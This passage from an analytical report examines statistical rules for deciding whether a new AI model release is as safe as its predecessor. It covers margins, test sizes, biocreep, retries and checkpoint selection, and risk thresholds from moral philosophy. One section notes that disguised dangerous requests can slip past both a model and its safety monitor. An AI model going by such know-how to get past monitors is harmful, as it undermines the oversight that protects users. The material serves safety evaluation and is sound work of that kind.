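For rare failures, the amount of data the developer can collect usually limits how small the margin can be. If a model's true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

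Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one. For two models with the same low failure rate *q*, tested on separate conversations, the number of conversations needed from each is approximately:

*n* = 2(1.645 + *z*)²/(*q* × (ln *R*)²)

Here *R* is the largest tolerable ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the baseline's, and *z* is again 1.282 for 90% power. If both models fail 0.05% of the time, ruling out a 1.5-fold rise takes about 210,000 conversations per model. Ruling out that rise requires roughly 104 failures from each model, so rarer failures take more conversations to collect.

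| Failure rate of both models | Conversations per model to rule out a doubling | To rule out a 1.5-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 71,000 | 210,000 |
| 0.005% | 710,000 | 2.1 million |
| One in a million | 36 million | 104 million |

A large developer could run the number of conversations in the first row, since OpenAI's simulation of deployment used more. Having both models continue the same conversations could reduce the numbers somewhat, if the two tend to fail in the same places. The number in the last row is not feasible, at least for replies that a grader has to read, and a grader that wrongly flagged even one safe reply in 100,000 would produce far more false flags than real failures.

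### What can replace a margin

When the tolerable difference is so small that a trial would have to be impossibly large, the FDA points drug companies to other trial designs. AI developers also have alternatives, but none shows that a very rare harm has not become more common.

One option is an absolute ceiling, a failure rate that no model may exceed, whatever its predecessor's rate was. Testing against a ceiling takes far fewer trials than comparing two models. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time. But a ceiling also produces false blocks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would pass that test only 55% of the time. A candidate could also have ten times the baseline's failure rate and still be under the ceiling.

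Targeted stress tests need fewer trials because they concentrate on dangerous requests. Suppose such requests make up one turn in 100,000. If a model handles 3,000 of them without a failure, it probably fails on fewer than one in 1,000, or one in 100 million turns overall. Getting the same bound from ordinary traffic would take 300 million turns. But this bound holds only if the 3,000 requests resemble what dangerous users will send, and those users will change their methods once they learn what doesn't work. A stress test with skilled attackers is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the failure rate.

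Layered safeguards are the third option. If a model fails on one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one unsafe answer in 100, then one dangerous request in 100,000 gets past both, provided the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures. But a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too. If the monitor misses a third of the unsafe answers the model actually gives, one dangerous request in 3,000 gets past both. The developer has to test attacks on the whole system, because multiplying the results of separate tests can make it look far safer than it is.

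For harms such as help with a biological weapon, even one success might be too many. In those cases, the decision has to rest mainly on whether the model has enough knowledge to give real help and whether the safeguards withstand determined attack. A small difference between two refusal rates adds very little to that decision.

### Deriving the margin from costs

For more common failures, a developer can derive the margin, the error rates and the size of the test from the same set of costs. Let *G* be the value of releasing the candidate instead of keeping the baseline, *N* the number of requests it will receive in a category, and *h* the harm of one unsafe answer. With a true loss of *L*, the release does extra harm of *N* × *h* × *L*. It is worthwhile only if that is less than *G*, so the break-even loss, which serves as the margin, is:

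*M* = *G*/(*N* × *h*)

Suppose the category will receive 100,000 requests, and the developer judges that the candidate's benefits would make up for 2,000 extra unsafe answers. The margin is then 2,000/100,000, or two percentage points. If each unsafe answer did ten times as much harm, the benefits would make up for only 200 extra unsafe answers, and the margin would be 0.2 percentage points.

By the same figures, the two errors are equally bad. Blocking an equally safe candidate forfeits benefits worth 2,000 unsafe answers. Releasing a candidate with a four-point loss causes 4,000 extra unsafe answers but brings those benefits, so the net harm is equivalent to 2,000 unsafe answers. If the two candidates are equally likely, the developer should therefore release whenever the measured loss is below two points. With 300 prompts and a flip probability of 6%, the developer would make each error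 about 8% of the time.

A four-point loss may also do damage that this sum leaves out, such as a hurried withdrawal and lost trust. If that makes the false pass ten times as bad as the false block, the developer should require a better score, by an amount that depends on the size of the test. The table gives the best cutoff for each size, and its last column shows the average harm from the two errors, counting a false block as 1.

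| Prompts | Release if the measured loss is below | Equally safe candidate blocked | Candidate with four-point loss passed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 points | 72% | 1.3% | 0.43 |
| 300 | 0.8 points | 27% | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| 600 | 1.4 points | 8% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

With 100 prompts, the candidate has to score at least 1.5 points higher than the baseline. With 1,000 prompts, it can score up to 1.7 points lower, because the developer can be more confident that the true loss is less than four points.

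The last column also shows when to stop adding prompts. If a false block costs the company $10 million, going from 300 prompts to 1,000 saves about $1.9 million on average, or roughly $2,700 per added prompt. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 saves only about $70 per added prompt, which may be less than an expert charges to write one.

This rule is more lenient at the margin than the usual non-inferiority test. With 1,000 prompts, it would pass a candidate with a true loss of exactly two points about a third of the time, compared with 5% for the usual test. That is acceptable if two points is the break-even loss, since releasing such a candidate does about as much good as harm. The 5% limit is appropriate if a loss that size would already be a disaster. The FDA draws a similar distinction. It insists that a trial rule out the loss of a drug's whole effect, but may accept one that rules out a loss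 of 52% when the clinical margin was 50%.

The hardest part of this calculation is choosing the inputs. Someone has to decide how many unsafe answers about self-harm better coding makes up for, say 2,000, and many people would refuse to make that comparison. If reasonable estimates range from 500 to 8,000, the margin could be anywhere from half a point to eight points. A developer that picks two points because it is a round number is making the same comparison without noticing. Writing the estimates down at least lets others see what the developer assumed and dispute it.

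### Margins chosen after the results

A developer that sets the margin after seeing the results can pass almost any candidate by choosing a number slightly above the upper bound on the loss. Suppose a candidate's true rate of unsafe answers in one category rises from 5% to 9%, a loss of four points. With 300 prompts, it would pass a test with a two-point margin about once in 1,000 attempts, but would pass with a seven-point margin about two-thirds of the time.

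*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence margin of seven points in either direction in a research comparison. The team was studying ways to change how often models take harmful actions with software tools, by adjusting the models' internal activity. They tested whether adjustments worked differently when the labels behind them came from a compressed copy's answers instead of the model's own. A reviewer suggested the margin after the team had inspected the main results. All five comparisons they tested fell within it.

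Bonás and colleagues labelled the analysis exploratory and wrote that nobody had specified the margin in advance or independently established that seven points was negligible. No release depended on the analysis, so the lack of a margin set in advance did no harm. But if a company wrote only that a new model was "equivalent within seven points" in a safety report, readers couldn't tell when the company had chosen that margin.

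The simplest remedy is to register the margin before testing, with a date that outsiders can verify. Gringras did this with the two-point margin in the scaffold study. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence the choice. The registration should also cover the metrics, whether each margin is absolute or relative, and the mix of prompts, since changing any of these can have the same effect as moving the margin.

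Registering a margin in advance doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a generous one. A company that has tested early versions of its model may already know that the candidate is about three points worse, and can register a margin of six. Someone who gains nothing from the launch needs to approve the margin. A drug company has to justify its margin to a regulator that can refuse to approve the drug. An AI developer could submit its margins and its estimates of exposure and harm to an outside auditor before the final tests begin.

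The approver also needs a rule for changing the margin, because a developer may learn while evaluating a candidate that a failure is more harmful than it thought. A tighter margin can apply immediately, but a looser one should wait for the next candidate, whose results nobody has seen yet.

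## What happens when the rule is applied release after release?

Over many releases, a no-regression rule can become much stricter or much looser than its wording suggests. If the threshold is the best score so far, lucky results keep raising it. If the rule allows retries after a failed test, or a small loss against each predecessor, developers can release models that are really less safe. A rule with a margin can even let a developer replace model A with B, B with C, and C with A, even when the developer knows exactly how safe each one is.

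### A bar that lucky scores raise

Suppose a developer stores each model's score, never retests it, and requires the next candidate to match the best score on file. Suppose also that eleven equally safe models are tested in one category. Ignoring ties, each model tested so far is equally likely to have the highest score, so the second model has a 1/2 chance of passing, the third has a 1/3 chance, and the eleventh has a 1/11 chance. On average, about two of the ten candidates after the first model would pass (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 = 2.02), most likely early ones.

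If the eleventh model must at least match the best previous score in each of 12 independent categories, its chance of passing is (1/11)¹², or about one in three trillion.

In the running example, the luck specific to each model on a shared set of 300 prompts has a standard deviation of about one point (1.4/√2). The best of ten such scores is on average 1.5 points better than the models' true level. A new model would therefore need a true rate of about 3.5% unsafe answers, instead of 5%, to have an even chance of passing in a single category. Because the bar rises through noise, it rises most on the noisiest tests, which is a problem even for people who want standards to keep rising. With half as many prompts, the bar would be 2.2 points too high.

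Retesting the baseline alongside each candidate removes much of the problem. On fresh prompts, a model that scored well by luck last time is no more likely than any other to do so again, and an equally safe candidate's chance of scoring lower in one category returns to 45%. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to fall on self-harm against OpenAI's older score for GPT-5.5, but rose against the newer one. Retesting takes computing time and requires the developer to keep the old model running. It also leaves the rule as strict as it was for a single release.

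### Trying again until it passes

A blocked team will want to run the test again, and may have a good reason, such as a server fault. But if it can repeat the test and keep the best result, noise makes a pass more likely. An equally safe candidate shows a fall in one category 45.3% of the time, so in five fresh attempts it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.453⁵) of passing at least once.

Less safe candidates gain too. The table compares a single attempt on 300 new prompts, the best of five attempts on 300 new prompts each, and a single comparison that pools all 1,500 prompts.

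| Candidate's true safety in one category | One attempt | Best of five attempts | All five pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the baseline | 55% | 98% | 52% |
| One point lower | 28% | 80% | 6% |
| Two points lower | 10% | 40% | 0.1% |

Pooling uses the same data and makes the test better at catching real losses. The harm comes from discarding the failed attempts.

The chance of release also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the team has to repeat all 12 categories each time, five attempts raise an equally safe candidate's chance only from one in 1,400 to about one in 280. If it can repeat just the categories that failed, up to five attempts each, the chance is 79%. Repeated attempts also weaken a non-inferiority test. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin passes a single attempt 5% of the time, but passes at least one of five 23% of the time.

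These figures assume new prompts for every attempt. Rerunning the same prompts produces new answers and grader labels, but any luck in the choice of prompts remains. Suppose half of the variance in the difference between the two scores comes from the answers and half from the choice of prompts. If the team reruns both models each time, the five results have a correlation of 0.5, and an equally safe candidate has an 83% chance of passing at least once, ignoring ties, compared with 97% on new prompts. If the team reruns only the candidate, the chance is about 73%. Retesting a lucky baseline on its old prompts would also remove only about half of its luck. At temperature zero, reruns change almost nothing.

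A developer can get the benefit of repeated attempts without rerunning anything. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and a team may test ten and submit the one with the best safety score. If all ten are exactly as safe as the baseline, the best one fails only if the baseline has the highest of the eleven scores, so it passes with probability 10/11. The same arithmetic made the stored bar hard to beat, but here it favours the candidate. If every checkpoint is one point less safe than the baseline, choosing the best of ten raises the chance of passing from 24% to 68%. Checkpoints from the same training run usually resemble one another, so in practice choosing the best one helps less than this.

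It is sensible to pick the checkpoint with the best safety score, but that score is a poor estimate of the checkpoint's safety because it partly reflects luck. The team can choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and apply the release rule to its score on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't affect the release decision. This takes twice as many prompts, and the second set stays unbiased only if nobody reuses it after a checkpoint fails.

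### Small losses that add up

If each release may score up to two points below its predecessor, the score can fall by up to 20 points over ten releases. The share of safe answers could drop from 95% to 75% without any single release exceeding the two-point margin.

Ten losses of exactly two points are very unlikely to all pass, because each has only a 5% chance. Smaller losses are more dangerous. With 10,000 prompts per category and a flip probability of 6%, a candidate that is one point less safe than its predecessor in a category passes there 99% of the time, and ten such candidates in a row all pass about 93% of the time. The rate of unsafe answers in that category would then triple, from 5% to 15%. A bigger test makes this decline more likely, because it passes losses smaller than the margin more reliably. A developer that can trade safety for capability also has a reason to use up the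 margin in every release.

Drug researchers call this biocreep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than B, a chain of successful non-inferiority trials could end with a drug that does nothing. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of conditions. Each chain had 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an approved drug. They set the first drug's true effect so that patients on placebo would have 1.5 times as many deaths or other bad outcomes as patients on the drug. A new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect.

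Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant. The simulation counted a drug as ineffective if patients on placebo had at most 1.1 times as many bad outcomes as patients on the drug. In most settings, fewer than about 1% of chains approved an ineffective drug. The rate reached 6% when the new drugs were much weaker than the first on average and the trials were small. In the case examined most closely, the standard treatment tended to alternate between getting better and getting worse. A new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the current one's, which probably helped keep biocreep rare.

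The rates rose when the drugs lost effect over time. In one version, the share of patients who could respond to this class of drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of chains then led to approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials lowered that share only to 10.2%. When the analysis also treated the comparison drug's estimated effect as exact, the share reached 48%, and up to 36% of chains led to approval of a drug that was worse than a placebo.

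In the versions above, new drugs varied around a fixed average. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also let that average follow the current standard, so that each new drug was typically a little weaker than the one before it. For one set of drugs, this raised the share of chains with an ineffective approval from zero to 23%, even with the correct statistics. This version looks more like AI development, because new models often build on their predecessors and a loss in one can carry over to the next. The simulation can't show how often AI developers lose safety this way, but it suggests that the risk is greatest when new candidates tend to be slightly worse than the current standard and each approved candidate becomes the next standard.

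Careless testing speeds up the decline. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of a false non-inferiority finding can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, and the worse drug may then become the standard for the next trial. Similarly, a grader that often misses unsafe answers makes a less safe model more likely to pass at each release, and that model may then become the baseline for the next one.

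### Fixed references and loss budgets

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the problem for software that diagnoses patients. Its maker can update it far more often than a drug company can replace a drug. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could fall no more than five points below the comparison model on either measure and had to beat it on at least one.

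In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update improved one measure, but after two updates both were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

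| What the update had to match | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved model, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved model let about nine updates through, and the model lost more than seven points. Comparing each update with the original model instead nearly stopped that decline. But this worked badly once the model had improved, because an update could be far worse than the current model and still beat the original. In the second simulation, it approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the model they replaced.

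The same could happen with a safety test. Suppose the reference model is safe on 95% of prompts, the margin is two points and the current model has reached 98%. A successor could drop to 93%, raising unsafe answers from 2% to 7%, and still be within the margin. The developer can prevent this by comparing the candidate with both the reference and the current model. It can also raise the reference when a new model is clearly safer, but it should require strong evidence on fresh prompts first, or the required score will start rising because of lucky results again.

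Testing against an old reference also takes more prompts, because its verdicts will probably differ from the candidate's more often than a recent model's would. If the flip probability rises from 6% to 9%, an equally safe candidate needs about 1,930 prompts instead of 1,290 for a 90% chance of passing one category with a two-point margin.

Medical researchers recommend similar anchors. *A victim of its own progress*, on drugs that prevent migraine, argues for tying margins partly to the original placebo trials of the comparison drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the creep that comes from repeatedly shortening a course of treatment and comparing each length with the previous one, by testing all the lengths in one trial. An AI developer can likewise run its last several models on the same new prompts. Adding up the differences from old reports is much less precise, since the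 sum of ten independent comparisons, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, has a standard error of 4.5 points.

A developer might set a total loss budget, under which no model may be more than three points less safe than the reference, however many releases there have been. Dividing those three points equally among ten releases would be impractical, because a margin of 0.3 points takes about 57,000 prompts per category. Testing each candidate against the reference with the full three-point margin is better, but it takes more prompts as the budget runs down. If the current model has already lost two points, an equally safe successor is only one point from the limit and needs about 5,140 prompts for a 90% chance of passing.

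False passes accumulate as well. If ten candidates are exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% means testing each candidate at the 0.5% level. With a two-point margin, this raises the number of prompts needed for an equally safe candidate from 1,290 to about 2,230 per category.

The most cautious policies in Feng and colleagues' study use such an error budget. Each test uses up part of it, and the policy recovers that part after a set number of rounds. If the budget had to last forever, too little would remain for later tests to approve good updates. Caution slowed progress somewhat when every proposal was four points better than the current model. The policy with the error budget averaged 75.3% sensitivity over the whole period, versus 77.1% for the policy that compared proposals only with the last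 approved model, though both ended at about 80%. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

### Models that beat each other in a circle

The next problem arises even without random error. Suppose a developer knows every model's true safety but ignores differences of up to 1.5 points. When it compares two models, it keeps the safer one if the difference is larger than that and the more capable one otherwise.

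| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 94 | 65 |
| C | 93 | 70 |

B replaces A because it is more capable and only one point less safe. C replaces B for the same reason. But A beats C because it is two points safer. If the developer considers going back to A after a complaint about C, the rule supports doing so, and then supports releasing B again.

The outcome also depends on the order in which the models are ready. Starting from A, the developer ends with C if B is ready first. If C is ready first, the developer must reject it because it is two points less safe than A, and then accepts B.

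Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, examined the underlying idea. Economists usually assumed that indifference carries over. Someone who doesn't care whether they get A or B, or whether they get B or C, shouldn't care whether they get A or C. Luce pointed out that this requires people to detect every difference in value, however small. With a threshold *m*, model X counts as safer than Y only if:

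safety of X − safety of Y > *m*

Counting one release as safer than another only when it scores more than *m* higher gives a semiorder. "Safer" is transitive, because if X is more than *m* above Y and Y is more than *m* above Z, then X is more than 2*m* above Z. But "about as safe" is not transitive, since A can be about as safe as B, and B as C, while A is safer than C. Losses can therefore accumulate over a chain of releases even if each release is about as safe as the one before it.

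A semiorder can't produce a cycle by itself, since it only leaves some pairs undecided. The cycle appears when a second criterion decides those pairs. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this combination a lexicographic semiorder. His example was an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores aren't perfectly reliable, and so ignores gaps of up to about three points and hires the more experienced applicant. With three suitably chosen applicants, the employer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky noted that such rules are especially attractive when the more important measure is noisy, which is also the reason for putting a margin in a safety rule.

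Tversky then looked for the pattern in people's choices. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in small steps. From 18 students, he picked eight whose early choices suggested a cycle, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Most picked the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Six of the eight made choices that went in a circle, and for five the result was statistically significant. When he explained the idea of circular preferences, the students were almost certain that their own were consistent.

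*Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor) reports that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) traces the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis. This dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't affect the case of a company that deliberately writes a margin into its release policy, where the cycle follows from the arithmetic.

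Comparing every model with a fixed reference removes the cycle. If A is the reference, B qualifies and C does not, whichever model is in use at the time. The developer can then rank the qualifying models by capability without contradiction. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, because a model 1.4 points below A qualifies and one 1.6 points below does not, though the two are almost equally safe.

### Limiting attempts and refreshing prompts

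The simplest limit on repeated attempts is to allow only one, on prompts the developer chose in advance, and to record any run the developer abandons. If a server fails, someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether to repeat the test. But an unlucky candidate then has no easy way to recover, so the test has to be large enough the first time.

A sequential test is more flexible because the developer can add data and check the result as often as it likes. Richter and colleagues base theirs on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before each batch of prompts, that the two models' scores will differ. The test flags a change if the gambler reaches $20. If the models behave identically, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

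In a simplified version, the gambler bets a fixed share of their money on each flip and wins if the flip goes against the candidate. A 13-to-5 split is significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, but even with the best possible fixed share, the gambler would turn $1 into only about $6. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the test somewhat less powerful. Richter and colleagues tried their test on models they had retrained to remove the safety training. Even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, it raised the alarm within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs.

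The test described by Richter and colleagues looks for any change in behaviour, including improvement, and finishing without an alarm doesn't prove that safety has held. The test can be set to tolerate small changes, but losses can still accumulate if the developer applies that tolerance to each release against its predecessor. One use that Richter and colleagues describe avoids this because a regulator would compare the model in service with a fixed reference, the version it had certified.

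Fresh prompts help with several of these problems. They provide a new sample, whereas reruns keep any luck in the original choice of prompts. They also guard against contamination as a test ages. But the developer has to pay for them and retest both the current model and the reference. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set can show whether an old failure has returned, while the fresh set gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate.

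Abbas and colleagues also propose reporting a version of the flip probability after each update, based on outcomes such as answering or refusing. Reviewers can use it to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure whether the changes made the model more or less safe. Ten updates that each changed 2% of outcomes could leave a model about as safe as it began or 20 points less safe, so the developer would still have to test the latest model against the first.

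## Does a rule with a margin still put safety first?

A rule with a margin puts safety first only when the safety loss is larger than the margin. With a two-point margin, no gain in coding can make up for a three-point safety loss, but any gain is enough to release a model known to be 1.5 points less safe. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem. People who believe some acts are wrong whatever the benefits need a rule for cases where they aren't sure whether an act is of that kind.

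### Zero risk, any risk or a threshold

Suppose it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, however much good it would do. Courts are never certain of guilt, so how large a chance of innocence should stop them from punishing someone? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds a serious fault in each:

- **Any chance at all.** No court could then punish anyone. In the same way, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything, since almost any act might break a promise one has forgotten.
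- **Only certainty.** The prohibition would then almost never apply.
- **A chance above some threshold.** This is more practical, but two acts can each be below the threshold while the pair is above it.

Jackson and Smith (2006) illustrated the trouble with thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Shooting a skier is permissible if the skier means to kill, and absolutely wrong if the skier doesn't realise the danger.

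Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so he may not shoot both. If each shot is instead judged separately, he may kill both with two bullets but not with one bullet that hits them both, which seems absurd.

Critics also ask why the threshold should be 10% and not 9% or 11%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, then painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so choosing the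 game would be irrational. Tarsney accepts that 50% is far too lenient for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum standard that other principles could make stricter.

### How much risk the release rules tolerate

Zero tolerance for regressions would block every candidate, because no finite test can rule out a tiny loss. A rule that blocks a model after any measured fall in safety therefore still accepts some risk of regression. Such a rule requires only that safety not get worse. A ban on all unsafe answers would block even the baseline, which gives them on 5% of prompts in the running example.

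Comparing the release rules with Huemer's threshold requires converting test results into probabilities, which depends on an assumption about how safe candidates usually are. If every true difference between the models is equally plausible before the test, a candidate that scores one prompt higher out of 300 still has about a 41% chance of being less safe in that category, yet it passes the strict rule. In a single category, the strict rule is therefore closer to a 50% threshold, blocking a candidate when a real loss is more likely than not.

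On the same assumption, a significance test at the 5% level blocks a candidate only when a real loss is at least 95% likely. A non-inferiority test with a two-point margin blocks it unless the chance of a loss of two points or more is below 5%.

The probabilities change a lot under a different assumption. Suppose nine candidates in ten are exactly as safe as the baseline in a given category, and the tenth has lost two points. A barely significant fall on 300 prompts then reflects a real loss about 30% of the time, not 95%. A board that wants to block at a certain probability of harm has to estimate how common real losses are, because the error rate alone doesn't give the probability that a blocked model is worse.

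The comparison with philosophy also fails because safety losses vary in size, whereas a defendant is either innocent or not. A candidate can pass a two-point margin even when a very large test makes it almost certain that the candidate is 1.5 points less safe. An argument for tolerating a small chance of wrongdoing doesn't justify accepting a small loss that is almost certain.

### Two changes that pass only separately

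Suppose a developer has two changes ready, a new set of training data and a faster way of running the model. Each lowers the safe rate in the same category by 1.5 points, whether or not the other is in place. If the developer releases them one at a time and compares each version with the one before, both pass a two-point margin. If it releases them together, users would end up with the same model, but the rule blocks the release because the loss is three points.

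This can easily happen with large real tests. With about 20,600 prompts and a 6% flip probability, each change has a 90% chance of passing, so both pass about 81% of the time, but the bundle would almost never pass.

The rule breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply if cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, because cutting one wire is then right only if you don't cut the other. The developer's two changes don't interact like that.

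If the effects of changes add up, any rule with a positive margin can allow two changes separately but reject them together, because two losses just inside the margin add up to more than the margin. A margin of zero avoids this problem, since two changes that each cause no loss also cause none together. A weighted total avoids it too, because if each change's benefits outweigh its safety loss, the combined benefits outweigh the combined loss.

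Bundling can also let a bad change pass. A change that loses three points would fail alone, but it passes if the developer combines it with an unrelated fix that gains two. The combined model may well be acceptable, but shipping only the fix would have produced a safer one.

One reply is to add up all the losses, as a developer does when it compares every release with a fixed reference. Huemer objects that adding up a person's risks leads to strange results in court. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would. Over millions of trials, even a very cautious legal system would almost certainly exceed any limit on total risk.

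That objection is weaker for a release board because, unlike trials of different defendants, successive changes accumulate in one model, and users experience their combined effect. It still partly applies inside a company. If the data team ships first and uses 1.5 points of the two-point margin, the board must block the other team's equally safe change, even if that change is more useful. The board can avoid this by considering the changes together and choosing the better one.

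Tarsney suggests the opposite reply, judging each choice separately even when one action carries out several. The marksman may then kill both skiers with one bullet, but only if he could also have shot them separately. Similarly, a release board would pass the three-point bundle if the developer could have shipped its parts separately, but reject the same loss from a single training run that can't be split. Tarsney admits that the result for the marksman is very counterintuitive, and the result for a release board is no less so.

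The same paper gives an argument that makes absolute rules look even harder to keep. Suppose a person may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do this, and so may one person a thousand times, first separately, then all at once, then by pressing a single button. If the risks are also linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, the person may now kill ten people for certain to save 10,000. Each step is hard to reject. A chatbot that handles a billion turns repeats small risks on a far larger scale, so a rule that limits only the risk in each answer could allow harm that is almost certain overall.

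A further proposal sets the limit separately for each person who might be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). Under this proposal, the marksman may shoot both skiers, because each has only a 6% chance of being wrongly killed. But Huemer points out that a 10% limit would forbid shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, yet allow firing a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent people. The problem is just as serious for widely used software. If an update gave each of 100 million users a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, about 100 people would be harmed, even though each user's risk was small.

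### Can strict priority ignore small risks?

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priority can lead to sensible choices under risk. Martin Smith explains and extends the proposal in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If a death counts as infinitely bad, a doctor has no reason to prefer a drug that kills 1% of patients to one that kills 20%, because both have an infinite expected loss. Lee-Stronach instead puts deaths and lesser harms, such as headaches, on separate scales and compares expected deaths first, so the doctor chooses the safer drug.

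This alone would still forbid a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive carries a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Lee-Stronach therefore also ignores risks below a set threshold. But Martin Smith shows that the result can depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned, and the policy is to ignore any risk below one in five million. A randomly chosen pill has a one-in-a-million chance of being poisoned, which is too high to ignore. But each particular poisoned pill has only a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen, so someone who counts the ten pills as separate outcomes can ignore them all.

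A release board could make the same mistake if it limits the number of extra failures. If it allows 10,000 per category, dividing one category into ten would allow 100,000. With a percentage margin, the danger is merging categories, because a pooled score can hide a large loss in one of them. A board can prevent both problems by fixing the categories before the test.

Lee-Stronach would ignore an outcome only if it is unlikely compared with the most likely one. At least one outcome then always counts, but Martin Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the decision. Smith would instead ignore outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. On his view, we can ignore the risk of a fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car, but not the risk of picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile, however large, because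 that would need no special explanation.

Smith's account probably doesn't help a release board much. If a model already answers 5% of prompts unsafely, another unsafe answer needs no special explanation, so the board couldn't ignore the risk. Smith also acknowledges a troubling gap, which is that a highly probable outcome could count as abnormal and therefore ignorable.

A more useful reply is to cap the value of the lesser benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives can approach 100 but never exceed it, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. If a real safety regression is also valued at −1,000, a model with benefits valued at 20 could be released with at most a 2% chance of one. The threshold is no longer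 arbitrary because it follows from the values the board assigns.

But with a fixed penalty of 1,000, the board would still have to block a candidate that was certain to be 1.5 points less safe. To allow that loss, it would have to penalize small losses less than large ones and weigh them against the benefits, which strict priority is supposed to prevent. The ceiling is also awkward because, as Martin Smith notes, it makes curing one more person's headache count for less when many others have already been cured.

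### Different rules for the same two models

Researchers who train systems to pursue several goals have developed more exact versions of these rules. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare several of them. Let *S* be a model's true safe rate and *K* the share of coding tasks it solves, both as percentages. The main options are:

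- **Absolute threshold:** compare the models on the smaller of *S* and a threshold *t*, and use *K* only to break ties. Safety above *t* earns no extra credit.
- **Slack:** find the best attainable *S*, keep every model within a fixed distance of it, and choose the one with the highest *K*.
- **Constraint:** choose the highest *K* among models with *S* ≥ *t*.
- **Weighted sum:** choose the highest *K* + *w* × *S*, where *w* is the number of coding points that one safety point is worth.

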